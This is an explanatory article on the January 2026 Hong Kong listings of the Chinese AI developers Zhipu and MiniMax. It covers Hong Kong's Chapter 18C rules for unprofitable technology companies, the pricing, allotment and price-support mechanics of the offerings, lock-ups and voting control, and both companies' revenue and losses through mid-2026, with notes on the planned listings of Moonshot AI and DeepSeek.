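# Chinese AI labs on the stock market in 2026: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

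## The four companies and the rules for listing an unprofitable AI developer

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In January 2026, they became the first large developers of general-purpose language models to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Both listed in Hong Kong, where Zhipu began trading on January 8 and MiniMax on January 9. Their share prices rose steeply over the following months and later fell a long way. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, two rivals are also preparing IPOs, Moonshot AI in Hong Kong in early 2027 and DeepSeek in Shanghai.

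Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had made a profit when it listed. Hong Kong has separate listing rules for technology companies that have not yet made a profit, and those rules affected who could buy the shares and when the earlier owners could sell.

### The companies

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019. Zhang Peng is chief executive. The company's legal name at listing was Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its main product is the GLM family of models, which it releases with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Its backers include the internet conglomerate Tencent and investment funds of several Chinese cities. Zhipu earns most of its money from businesses and government bodies that pay for its models and for help using them. It was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue,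 and the second-largest overall, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the listing. The US government put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025.

MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in December 2021 by former researchers at the computer-vision firm SenseTime, led by Yan Junjie. The games company miHoYo gave it early funding, and Alibaba invested in 2024. MiniMax makes text, speech and music models, the video generator Hailuo, and Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters. It sells mainly to consumers, many of them outside China, and also charges developers to use its models. *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026), an AFP report in The Star from the week of the listings, noted that Disney, Universal and other US entertainment companies were suing MiniMax for copyright infringement.

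Moonshot AI is younger and still private. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded it in Beijing in March 2023. Yang had studied at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Its models and chatbot are called Kimi, and it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The company earns money from subscriptions and developer fees. Its annual recurring revenue was about US$200 million in April 2026. That measure scales current subscription and usage income up to a full year, so it can be much higher than audited revenue.

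DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which owns and funds it. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems at low cost. It gives away its model weights and its chatbot, and charges developers to use its models through its own servers.

### Why they turn to the stock market

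A developer pays for a model long before the model earns anything. Training takes months on thousands of specialised chips, and researchers command high salaries. A model loses much of its commercial value once a rival releases a better one, and the developer then has to spend again. The computing needed to serve users also costs money. MiniMax took in about US$79 million in 2025 but still ran at a loss. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by The Star, did not expect Zhipu or MiniMax to be profitable soon, and thought profits would require much cheaper computing and far more demand to spread its cost across. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said at the time that computing costs were gradually falling.

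Private investors can cover such losses for some years, but venture funds have to return money to their own backers. Shengyun Lu, a consultant in the same report, pointed out that an IPO pays for research and also lets early investors sell their shares. Those two purposes conflict once trading starts, because selling by early investors can lower the price the company gets in its next share sale.

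Chinese AI companies also find it harder to raise money from American investors. In a notice dated 19 December 2025, Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) ruled out offering its shares to US persons and cited the US rule that has restricted American investment in Chinese technology since January 2025.

### How a Hong Kong offering proceeds

The company first hires a sponsor, an investment bank that vouches for it to the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong. The sponsor files an application with a nearly complete draft of the prospectus. If the filing is open, the exchange posts the draft on its website with the offering's price and size blacked out, and competitors can study the accounts months before any shares are sold. If the filing is confidential, the draft stays private until after the exchange has heard the application. Until 24 July 2026, only some applicants, including biotech and specialist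 technology companies, could file confidentially. The exchange then extended the option to everyone, according to *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026), published by its owner, HKEX. If the exchange returns an unfinished application, it now names all the professional firms that prepared it and gives its reasons.

A Chinese company must also file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland regulator, within three working days of applying. This rule has applied since March 2023 and also covers foreign holding companies whose business is mainly in mainland China. The CSRC has 20 working days to finish once the papers are complete, but time spent answering its questions doesn't count, and the wait often lasts months. The exchange expects to see the CSRC's notice of completion before it proceeds with the application.

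The exchange's Listing Committee then holds a hearing, at which it approves the application, asks for more or refuses. Hong Kong's market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), makes a separate decision, and so far it has only been able to object or let the company through. Amended rules, expected to take effect in the first quarter of 2027, will also let it attach conditions that continue after the listing, according to *港证监修订上市规则，四大亮点重塑IPO监管* (赵, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news agency. The SFC has in mind cases such as abnormally high underwriting commissions or share allotments that do not look genuine. Moonshot's reported date would fall at about the time the amended rules take effect.

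The banks then market the shares. Their analysts brief large investors, the company's managers meet those investors, and the banks record how many shares each fund would take and at what price, which they call building the book. The company may not make an offer to the public until it has registered a final prospectus with the Registrar of Companies. Zhipu stressed this in its notice of 19 December and said that there was no guarantee of an offering. Trading began twenty days later, so the public part of the process can be very short.

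MiniMax's draft prospectus describes the usual pricing method. The company and its lead banks agree on a final price within a published range, and if they have not agreed by noon on the set day, the offer lapses. Members of the public pay the top of the range plus small fees when they apply, and get the difference back if the final price is lower. The banks then allot shares to institutions based on the orders collected from them, and to the public by ballot if there are too few shares to go round. Trading cannot start until the exchange has approved a list of everyone who received shares in the institutional part. The banks can cancel the offer in certain events, normally until 8 a.m. on the first trading day.

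### The financial terms, with invented numbers

Suppose investors agree that a private company with 80 million shares has a pre-money valuation of HK$640 million, or HK$8 a share. They then buy 10 million new shares for HK$80 million. The company's post-money valuation is HK$720 million, because it now owns the new cash. If a headline doesn't label a valuation as pre-money or post-money, readers can misjudge it by the full amount raised.

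A year later the company, which has 90 million shares, sells 10 million new ones in an IPO at HK$10 each, raising HK$100 million. Its market capitalisation, the share price multiplied by the number of shares in issue, is then HK$1 billion.

Before the offer opened, some funds, known as cornerstone investors, had agreed to buy 5 million of the 10 million shares at whatever price was set. Cornerstone investors get a fixed allotment in return for not selling for six months. The exchange kept that period when it revised its IPO rules in August 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *HKEx Issues Conclusions on Optimizing IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* (2025). These investors' names reassure other buyers, and their agreement not to sell reduces the number of shares available for trading.

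Of the other 5 million shares, the company sets aside 500,000 for the public, or 5% of the whole offer, and 4.5 million for other institutions. The public applies for 30 million shares, sixty times the number set aside for it. A rule called the clawback moves shares from institutions to the public when public demand is high, and here it raises the public's portion to 20% of the offer, or 2 million shares. The cornerstone allotment is normally fixed, so the extra 1.5 million shares come from the other institutions, whose portion falls to 3 million. Funds that missed out may buy shares in the market on the first day of trading.

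The banks may also hold an over-allotment option, a right to sell up to about 15% more shares at the offer price. In this example, they sell 11.5 million shares at the outset and borrow the extra 1.5 million from an existing shareholder. If the price rises, they use the option, so the company issues 1.5 million more shares at HK$10 and raises another HK$15 million, and the lender gets its shares back. If the price falls below HK$10, the banks let the option lapse and buy the 1.5 million shares in the market instead, which supports the price.

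A lock-up is a period in which certain shareholders may not sell. If it covers all 90 million old shares and the cornerstone investors' 5 million, then, ignoring the over-allotment, only 5 million of the 100 million shares can trade. These tradable shares are the free float. A few eager buyers could drive the price to HK$20, which would give the company a market capitalisation of HK$2 billion even though its free float is worth only HK$100 million. After six months the cornerstone investors can sell, and the free float doubles. Free float differs from public float, which excludes shares held by insiders and very large holders, as Chambers' *New Open Market Requirements and IPO Offering Mechanisms in Hong Kong* explains. A small cornerstone investor's locked shares can therefore count towards the public float but not the free float.

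If the company wants more cash when its shares trade at HK$20, it can do a placing, which means selling new shares quickly to selected investors, usually below the market price. It might sell 5 million shares at HK$18 and raise HK$90 million. Every existing holder then owns a slightly smaller part of the company, and the float grows.

### Chapter 18C

The ordinary route to a Hong Kong listing requires profits or substantial revenue. For a company that is burning cash, the lowest revenue requirement is HK$500 million in the latest year, together with a market capitalisation of HK$4 billion. Chapter 18C of the listing rules, in force since 31 March 2023, opened a route for "specialist technology companies" that fail those tests. HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies* lists five qualifying industries: next-generation information technology, advanced hardware and software, advanced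 materials, new energy and environmental protection, and new food and agriculture technologies. Artificial intelligence comes under information technology, and the exchange's guidance specifically mentions natural language processing.

Rule 18C.03(4), in the full text of HKEX's *Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies* (2023), defines a "commercial company" as one with revenue of at least HK$250 million (about US$32 million) in its latest audited year. An applicant with less is a "pre-commercial company". Only sales from the specialist technology business count, so a developer cannot reach the threshold with investment gains or barter deals. HKEX's *Joint Announcement of the SFC and the Exchange* (2024) announced a temporary cut in the minimum market capitalisations, from the original HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion to the figures in the table, for applications submitted by 31 August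 2027.

| | Commercial company | Pre-commercial company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, latest audited year | HK$250 million or more | Below HK$250 million |
| Minimum market capitalisation | HK$4 billion | HK$8 billion |
| Research and development as a share of operating expenditure | At least 15% | At least 30% if revenue is HK$150 million or more, otherwise at least 50% |
| Lock-up for controlling shareholders, founders, senior managers and key technical staff | 12 months | 24 months |
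| Lock-up for certain earlier investors | 6 months | 12 months |

Developers of this size have little trouble meeting the market capitalisation test. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion in its offering, more than the minimum market capitalisation for a commercial company. A developer that spends heavily on training will also pass the research test easily, because the exchange counts cloud fees and data centre running costs as research spending when they serve research, and leaves the cost of sales out of total spending.

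Both kinds of company must also have worked in their present line of business, and on its research, for at least three financial years, though the exchange may accept two in exceptional cases. (Moonshot was founded in March 2023, so its third full calendar year ends in December 2026.) They must also have attracted substantial outside investment. The benchmark in the 2023 guidance is a group of two to five experienced, independent investors who invested at least a year before the application and who together hold 10% of the company or have invested HK$1.5 billion. At least two of them must each hold 3% or have invested HK$450 million. The exchange relies on these investors' judgment because it cannot easily value a loss-making laboratory itself.

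Under Chapter 18C, independent professional investors must take at least half of the shares in the offering, and Morgan Lewis confirms that the August 2025 changes kept this rule. Cornerstone investors can count towards the half, which weakens the safeguard somewhat because they commit before the final price is known. In the 2023 text, the public starts with 5% of the offer, and its portion rises to 10% when demand reaches ten times that amount and to 20% at fifty times. Mondaq's *Hong Kong Capital Markets Update* (2025) sets out the choice that ordinary applicants have had since August 2025: either 5% with a clawback to as much as 35%, or a fixed portion of between 10% and 60% with no clawback. Chapter 18C therefore leaves more of a heavily oversubscribed offer with institutions than the first of those options does. It also requires shares worth at least HK$600 million to be freely tradable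 at listing, which is small for a company worth tens of billions.

A pre-commercial company must also show a credible path to HK$250 million of revenue, and its main reason for listing must be to raise the money to get there. Its working capital, including the IPO money, must cover 125% of its costs for at least a year. Those costs exclude equipment purchases but include repayments on loans taken out to buy equipment, so a developer that rents its computing has to hold more cash than one that has already paid for its chips. After listing, the company must use each half-yearly and annual report to describe its progress towards the revenue target, update earlier forecasts and warn prominently that it may never reach the target. It needs the exchange's consent to fundamentally change its business. If its operations become too small to justify a listing, the exchange can give it at most 12 months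 to recover before delisting it.

MiniMax applied as a pre-commercial company and warned in its draft prospectus that such companies face "a higher risk of corporate failure". A company may ask the exchange to lift this designation once its audited accounts show enough revenue to qualify as commercial. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was roughly HK$615 million, far above the threshold. Once the designation is lifted, the extra reporting stops and the lock-ups shorten to those of a commercial company, although restricted holders must wait until at least the 30th day after the announcement to sell.

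The same HK$615 million would also satisfy the ordinary revenue test. Until 24 July 2026, that would have barred a new applicant from using Chapter 18C, because HKEX required any company that could pass an ordinary test to list by the ordinary route. HKEX removed this bar on that date, so a fast-growing developer can now choose between the two routes. 赵 reports that the exchange plans to consult on Chapter 18C in the first half of 2027 and sees room to lower the market capitalisation thresholds further.

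### H shares and Cayman companies

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong, but as different kinds of legal entity. Zhipu is a joint stock company incorporated in mainland China. It sold H shares, which are shares of a mainland company that trade in Hong Kong, so its shareholders own part of the Chinese company itself. MiniMax has an offshore structure. Its shareholders own part of MiniMax Group Inc., a Cayman Islands company, which owns the Chinese operating companies or, where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, controls them through contracts. These contracts give a weaker claim than shares do because they depend on Chinese courts and regulators continuing to tolerate them.

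Chinese start-ups chose the Cayman Islands for years because foreign venture funds knew the law there and could get their money out easily. A Cayman company can also easily give a founder's shares extra votes, known as weighted voting rights. MiniMax has these rights, and it warns in its draft prospectus that their holder can influence the result of shareholder votes regardless of how others vote. Hong Kong used to limit such shares to ten times the votes of an ordinary share, but since July 2026 it has allowed twenty times for companies worth at least HK$40 billion at listing.

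Lock-ups are the difference between mainland and Cayman companies that matters most for the share price. Chinese company law bars all holders of a mainland company's pre-IPO shares from selling them for a year after the listing, even if the exchange's rules would allow it. A Cayman company's early investors face no such blanket ban and are bound only by Chapter 18C and any agreements they have signed. Some of a mainland company's older shares may not be H shares, and their owners need a further CSRC filing to convert them before they can trade in Hong Kong. Market capitalisation usually includes these shares anyway, valued at the price set by the few that do trade.

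A mainland company can also list in Shanghai more easily than a Cayman company can, and Hong Kong accepts a smaller float from companies with shares listed in both cities. Moonshot is reportedly changing its corporate structure before it lists.

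## How Zhipu and MiniMax sold their shares in January 2026

Zhipu took applications for shares from the public from 30 December 2025 to noon on 5 January 2026, and MiniMax from 31 December to noon on 6 January, so anyone in Hong Kong could apply for both for most of a week. The same bank, China International Capital Corporation (CICC), was responsible for supporting both share prices once trading began.

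At their offer prices, Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth about HK$51 billion. After one day of trading, Zhipu's market capitalisation was about HK$58 billion and MiniMax's was about HK$107 billion.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Shares first offered | 37,419,500 | 25,389,220 |
| Shares sold, before over-allotment | 37,419,500 | 29,197,600 |
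| Offer price | HK$116.20, fixed in advance | HK$165, from a range of HK$151–165 |
| Money raised, before over-allotment | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Cornerstone investors | 11 | 14 |
| Public demand, as a multiple of the shares first set aside | About 1,159 | About 1,837 |
| Over-allotment shares | 5,612,900 | 4,379,600 |
| Money raised, with over-allotment | HK$5.00 billion | HK$5.54 billion |
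| Part of the company sold, with over-allotment | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Closing price on the first day | HK$131.50 (up 13%) | HK$345 (up 109%) |

### Price and size

Zhipu set a single price of HK$116.20 a share in its offering notice, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *全球發售*. Its bank could lower the price before applications closed but could not raise it.

MiniMax used the more common method, a price range, and had to set the final price by noon on 7 January. It chose the top of the range, HK$165. Zhipu's shares didn't start trading until the next day, so MiniMax and its banks had to choose a price before the stock market had valued any large developer of general-purpose language models. They could see the orders from institutions, but could learn little from them about what buyers would pay above HK$165, because no buyer needed to offer more.

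MiniMax could sell more shares if demand was strong. Its banks had an offer size adjustment option, which let them add 3,808,380 shares, or 15%, up to two business days before the listing, and they used it in full. They also had an over-allotment option for a further 15% of the enlarged offer. With both, MiniMax sold about 33.6 million shares at HK$165 each, almost a third more than it had first offered. Zhipu had only an over-allotment option.

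MiniMax's terms also stopped the banks from passing unwanted shares to small investors at the full price. If institutions did not want all their shares, the banks could move some of them to the public, up to double the public's original allotment, but only if they set the price at the bottom of the range, HK$151. The same condition applied to moving shares if institutions took all of theirs and public demand was less than ten times the shares set aside. Demand was so high that the condition never applied.

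Both companies sold only a small stake. Zhipu's new shares made up 8.5% of the company before the over-allotment and 9.7% after it. Zhipu had raised over RMB 8.36 billion in eight private funding rounds, and the share sale still brought in more than half that amount, HK$5 billion.

Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of its net proceeds, or HK$2.92 billion before the over-allotment, on research into general-purpose models. *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), published by Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu is a tenant, also gives the 70% figure. Zhipu allocated about HK$417 million each to the platform through which customers use its models, to partnerships and strategic investments, and to working capital. At the rate Zhipu spent on research in the first half of 2025, the HK$2.92 billion would last about ten months.

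### Public demand

The smallest application was 20 shares for MiniMax, which cost HK$3,333 including fees, and 100 shares for Zhipu, which cost HK$11,737. Small investors could therefore enter MiniMax's ballot for less than a third of the money, which may partly explain the higher demand for its shares.

Most applicants got no shares. According to etnet's *Super Quote*, someone who applied for a single lot of 20 MiniMax shares had a 2.81% chance of getting it. An investor had to apply for 200 lots, which required HK$666,656, to be sure of receiving one lot worth HK$3,300.

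The public applied for about HK$385 billion of MiniMax shares and HK$252 billion of Zhipu shares, but these totals are a poor measure of how much people wanted to own. Applicants who expect to receive a tiny fraction of their order have good reason to ask for far more than they want, and those who applied through a broker paid in advance only as much as the broker required. An oversubscription multiple above 1,000 is good evidence that many people expected the price to rise, but much weaker evidence of how many shares the public would have bought if everyone had received a full allotment.

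The subscription multiples are also based on the small number of shares first set aside for the public, which for Zhipu was 1,871,000, or 5% of the offer. The clawback raised the public's portion to 20%, about 7.5 million shares, so the public had applied for roughly 290 times as many shares as it received. Demand for MiniMax was also far above the fifty-times level at which Chapter 18C gives the public 20%.

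### Zhipu's small free float

Linklaters counted 11 cornerstone investors in Zhipu's offer, who together put in more than HK$2.98 billion. They received 25.68 million shares, or 68.63% of the offer before over-allotment. The number of shares left for everyone else is simple to work out:

- Zhipu offered 37.42 million shares. Without the cornerstone investors' 25.68 million, about 11.74 million remained.
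- The public received about 7.48 million of those. Other institutions received about 4.26 million, or 11% of the offer.
- Zhipu had 440.23 million shares in all, so the 11.74 million were 2.7% of the company.

Those 11.74 million shares were worth HK$1.36 billion at the offer price, more than twice the HK$600 million that Chapter 18C requires to be freely tradable. A modest order could still move Zhipu's market capitalisation by billions of Hong Kong dollars.

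The 2.7% is only an approximate count of the shares that could trade on the first day. The bank had also allotted 5.6 million over-allotment shares, and some investors had agreed to receive their shares late so that it could deliver to others on time. If the investors who waited were cornerstone investors, who couldn't sell anyway, as many as 17.35 million shares, or 3.9% of the company, could have traded on the first day. Not everyone who could sell wanted to, so the number of shares on offer at any moment was smaller than either figure.

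A small float makes the price more sensitive to orders in both directions, and Zhipu's price needed support on the first day.

### Price support and the over-allotment options

Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) reported on 4 February that CICC had bought 722,600 of its shares in the market to support the price. CICC paid between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20 a share and made its last purchase on 8 January, the first day of trading, so it must have bought all of them that day. The shares therefore traded at or slightly below the offer price at some point that day, even though the public had applied for more than a thousand times the number originally set aside for it and the shares closed 13% above that price.

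CICC later sold the same number of shares at between HK$190.70 and HK$262, making a gross profit of between HK$54 million and HK$105 million. It exercised the over-allotment option in full on 4 February, the last possible day. Zhipu issued all 5,612,900 shares at HK$116.20 and received another HK$632.6 million after costs. The new shares were due to start trading on 9 February. If CICC had kept the shares it sold and used them to cover part of the over-allotment, Zhipu would have issued 722,600 fewer shares and raised about HK$84 million less.

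The banks exercised MiniMax's over-allotment option much sooner, on 9 January, the company's first day of trading. The option raised about HK$720 million before costs. Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions* lists the extra allotment and the exercise of the option, but no share purchases in the market. CICC did not need to buy shares to support the price, because they closed at more than double the offer price.

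### Commercial status

Zhipu listed as a commercial company under Chapter 18C because its 2024 revenue of RMB 312 million, roughly HK$340 million, was above the HK$250 million threshold. MiniMax's revenue was below the threshold, so it listed as a pre-commercial company.

HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* list MiniMax as MINIMAX-WP, where W marks weighted voting rights and P marks a pre-commercial company. HKEX gave Zhipu's short name as KNOWLEDGE ATLAS, with neither letter. The P is a warning to investors that the business is at an early stage, but MiniMax's shares still rose far more on their first day of trading than Zhipu's did.

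### Votes

MiniMax has two classes of shares. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, according to *Share Capital*, a chapter of the company's draft prospectus. The public bought Class A shares. Yan Junjie holds 74.1 million Class B shares, and the chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, holds the other 7 million.

The draft prospectus left out the resulting percentages, but they can be calculated from the share counts. MiniMax's *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders* adds 5 million Class A shares to the holdings that Yan controls. After the over-allotment, Yan has about 25% of the shares and about 71% of the votes, while investors who bought in the offering together have 10.7% of the shares and about 3% of the votes. Yan has enough votes to decide an ordinary resolution even if all the other shareholders vote the other way.

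Hong Kong's rules limit this power on five matters, where every share has one vote:

- changes to the company's constitution
- changes to the rights of a class of shares
- the appointment or removal of independent directors
- the appointment or removal of auditors
- a voluntary winding-up of the company

Yan has about a quarter of the votes on these. Yan and Yun would each lose all their extra votes if they died, left the board or became unable to serve as a director. Each would also lose the extra votes on any Class B shares they transferred to someone else.

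Zhipu has no such shares, and its founders rely instead on a pact under which Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng, another shareholder and three entities vote the same way. Together they held 33.03% of Zhipu before the offering and 30.22% after it. The over-allotment reduced their stake to about 29.8%, just under the 30% at which Hong Kong's listing rules normally treat a shareholder as controlling a company.

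That is enough to influence most votes, but the group cannot pass an ordinary resolution without support from others. It can block a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority if holders of more than about a tenth of the shares do not vote. Outside investors in Zhipu can therefore influence decisions if they act together. The pact also works only while its members honour it, whereas MiniMax's extra votes are part of the shares themselves.

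Later share sales would also affect control differently at the two companies. Each new share Zhipu issues would reduce the founders' voting power in proportion. MiniMax's shareholders authorised the directors to issue new Class A shares equal to up to 20% of the company, or about 62 million shares, before the next annual meeting. Even if they issued all of them, Yan would still have about two-thirds of the votes.

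### The first day of trading

*AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026) put Zhipu's market capitalisation at HK$57.89 billion, at HK$131.50 a share. At that price, the shares sold in the offering, excluding the over-allotment, had gained about HK$570 million in value, or 13%.

MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165 each before the over-allotment, raising HK$4.8 billion. The shares closed at HK$345 on their first day of trading, which gave the buyers a gain of about HK$5.3 billion.

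MiniMax's offer price looks low in hindsight, and some people would say it lost the company HK$5.3 billion. The cost can also be measured in ownership. At HK$345 a share, MiniMax could have raised the same HK$4.8 billion by selling about 14 million shares instead of 29.2 million, and its earlier owners would have kept about 5% more of the company.

But MiniMax could not simply have collected another HK$5.3 billion. The closing price of HK$345 came from trading in a limited number of shares, among people who had chosen to buy that day. Investors might not have bought all 29.2 million shares at that price, and a price close to it would probably have put off some of the institutions and small investors who applied at HK$165. Part of the gain was also only on paper, because the cornerstone investors' shares were locked up until July.

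A low offer price also has some benefits for the company, because investors who have made money are more likely to buy when it next sells shares. MiniMax expected to keep needing capital. It is impossible to tell from one day's trading whether that goodwill was worth 5% of the company.

MiniMax may have risen so much more than Zhipu partly because a wider group of investors could buy shares in its offering. Zhipu excluded all US persons, while MiniMax could sell to large American institutions under an exemption in US securities law. Funds that received fewer MiniMax shares than they had ordered could then buy more in the market on 9 January.

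Listing a day after Zhipu probably helped MiniMax too. MiniMax had already set its offer price when Zhipu began trading, but investors who bought MiniMax shares on the first day of trading had seen Zhipu close up 13% the day before, while Zhipu's first buyers had no comparable company to look at.

MiniMax's consumer apps can add users quickly without a new contract for each one, while Zhipu depends more on business and government customers and is on the US export blacklist. An investor could reasonably have preferred MiniMax for these reasons when both companies were priced at HK$51 billion.

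This last explanation is plausible for January, but it does not fit what happened later. By early July, Zhipu's shares traded at about 15 times their offer price, according to figures in The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu MiniMax face pressure as 50b lock ups expire*. If investors had decided in January that Zhipu had the weaker business, they changed their minds within six months. It is safer to attribute the first-day gap to demand for each share that day, at that price, than to a considered judgment of the two companies.

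### Who may sell, and when

Chinese company law bars Zhipu's pre-listing shareholders from selling for one year, until January 2027. The ban covers 402.8 million shares, about 90% of the company after the over-allotment.

The number of H shares therefore overstates how many can be traded. When Zhipu listed, it converted 178.3 million of its older shares into H shares, more than four times as many as it sold in the offering. The converted shares count as H shares from the first day, but their owners can't sell them until a year after the listing. The other 224.5 million older shares remained unlisted.

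The calendar below assumes that MiniMax keeps its pre-commercial designation.

| Date | Zhipu: who may start selling | MiniMax: who may start selling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 January 2026 | The public and institutions that are not cornerstone investors (11.7 to 17.4 million shares) | The public and institutions that are not cornerstone investors |
| 8 and 9 July 2026 | Cornerstone investors (25.68 million shares) | Cornerstone investors |
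| January 2027 | All earlier shareholders, for the 178.3 million shares already converted into H shares | Earlier investors covered by Chapter 18C |
| After January 2027 | Owners of the 224.5 million unlisted shares, if they convert them | |
| January 2028 | | Controlling shareholders, founders, senior managers and key technical staff |

The number of Zhipu shares that could trade had its first large increase in July, from 17.4 million to 43 million, when the lock-up on the cornerstone investors' shares ended. These investors had paid HK$2.98 billion for their shares in January, and the shares were worth HK$41.3 billion at the closing price on 7 July, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). The investors were now free to sell, but most pledged to keep their shares, and the price rose.

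Many more shares will become tradable in January 2027, when the 178.3 million converted shares will raise the total from 43 million to about 221 million, leaving aside any that Zhipu has issued since the offering. Many owners of the converted shares are venture funds that invested years ago, so they have more reason to sell than a cornerstone investor who bought in January 2026. Not all of these shares can reach the market at once, because directors and senior managers may sell no more than a quarter of their holdings in a year while they remain in office.

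It is harder to determine when MiniMax's investors can sell, because MiniMax is a Cayman company and the Chinese ban does not apply to it. Its private investors held 171.4 million preferred shares, which became Class A shares at the listing and made up about 55% of the company. The Chapter 18C lock-up covers only some of those investors.

The lock-ups would also end sooner if the exchange lifted the pre-commercial designation. The earlier investors' lock-up would end in July 2026, and the founders' would end in January 2027, a year sooner than in the table. Both dates are subject to the 30-day wait after the announcement.

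Even then, Yan would have a reason not to sell that doesn't apply to Zhipu's founders. Yan would lose ten votes with each Class B share sold, because these shares become ordinary one-vote shares when their owner sells them.

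## What Zhipu and MiniMax earned, spent and disclosed

Zhipu and MiniMax each took in more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and each spent more than twice its first-half revenue on research. The table covers their accounts from 2024, the last full year in their prospectuses, to June 2026. Zhipu, now legally named Z.AI Co., Ltd., reports in renminbi (RMB), and MiniMax reports in US dollars.

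| | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending | Cost of sales | Cash at end of period | Net loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhipu, RMB million** | | | | | | | |
| 2024 | 312 | 56.3% | 2,195 | 137 | 2,269 | 2,958 | 2,466 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 50.0% | 1,595 | 95 | 2,552 | 2,358 | 1,752 |
| 2025 | 724 | 41.0% | 3,180 | 428 | 2,259 | 4,718 | 3,182 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 26.4% | 2,131 | 702 | 3,994 | 2,072 | 1,964 |
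| **MiniMax, US$ million** | | | | | | | |
| 2024 | 30.5 | 12.2% | 189.0 | 26.8 | 880.6 | 465.2 | 244.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 12.1% | 124.3 | 26.7 | – | 402.2 | 138.7 |
| 2025 | 79.0 | 25.4% | 252.8 | 59.0 | 1,050.3 | 1,871.6 | 250.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 17.9% | 296.9 | 95.8 | 1,322.8 | 358.0 | 293.0 |

The 2025 figures come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*. The 2026 figures come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. They are unaudited, though each company's auditor reviewed the accounts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of sales. MiniMax's cash figure includes deposits and investment products, while Zhipu's does not.

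### Two ways of selling a model

Zhipu began by installing models on its customers' own servers. A bank or government body that wants to keep its data in-house pays Zhipu to set up and adapt a model there, and Zhipu records the revenue when the customer accepts the work. The work is labour-intensive, and staff pay made up more than half of Zhipu's cost of sales in 2024, while computing made up less than a quarter. The margin was high, at 66%, but growth depended on continually winning new contracts, and five customers supplied 45.5% of that year's revenue.

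Zhipu's other business is selling access to models that run on computers it mostly rents. Customers either subscribe or pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Zhipu introduced a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, in 2025.

MiniMax also sells access by the token, but until 2026 it earned most of its money from consumer apps. In its draft prospectus, it reported revenue of US$53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025, with 71% coming from the apps. Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73.1% of total revenue.

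MiniMax's two main apps were Talkie, a character-chat app called Xingye in China, and Hailuo, a video generator launched only in 2024. Talkie had about 20 million monthly users and earned US$18.8 million, mostly from advertising. Hailuo had 5.6 million monthly users and earned US$17.5 million, mostly from subscriptions. Over the nine months, Hailuo earned about US$3 per monthly user and Talkie a little under US$1, which helps explain why Hailuo's revenue had nearly caught up.

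### The shift to paid access in 2026

Paid access supplied 26.3% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 and 86.5% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from it grew from RMB 29 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB 825 million a year later. Zhipu attributes this mainly to better models for programming and other long tasks, which use far more tokens than a chat. It also raised its prices, and by the end of August the average price was about double its level at the start of the year, while customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens.

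Revenue from installations fell by 20.5%, to RMB 129 million. Zhipu says it became more selective about projects and that some customers moved to paid access. The fall was much steeper from the second half of 2025, when installations brought in RMB 372 million, but that is a poor comparison because only a tenth of Zhipu's 2024 installation revenue came in the first half of the year.

MiniMax's revenue mix shifted in the same direction. Revenue from its developer platform and other business services grew eightfold to US$73.9 million, or 63.4% of the total. App revenue doubled, but its share fell to 36.6%. The Chinese mainland's share of revenue rose from 28% to 39%, because sales there grew more than fivefold while sales elsewhere roughly tripled. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* linked the growth to demand for Chinese models that cost less than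 American ones.

In January, an investor could treat Zhipu as a supplier to Chinese institutions and MiniMax as a maker of consumer apps for users outside China. By June, both companies earned most of their revenue by selling model access to businesses and developers. They compete for many of the same programmers, who can switch models quickly if another is better or cheaper.

Zhipu describes its new revenue as recurring, but much of it appears to come from usage fees rather than subscriptions. It recorded only RMB 100 million of its half-year revenue over time, as is normal for subscription income. It recorded at least RMB 726 million of its paid-access revenue at a point in time, which fits fees for tokens already used. Customers who pay these fees may well return every day, but they have not committed to future purchases. The same doubt applies to any recurring-revenue figure that includes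 usage, such as Moonshot's.

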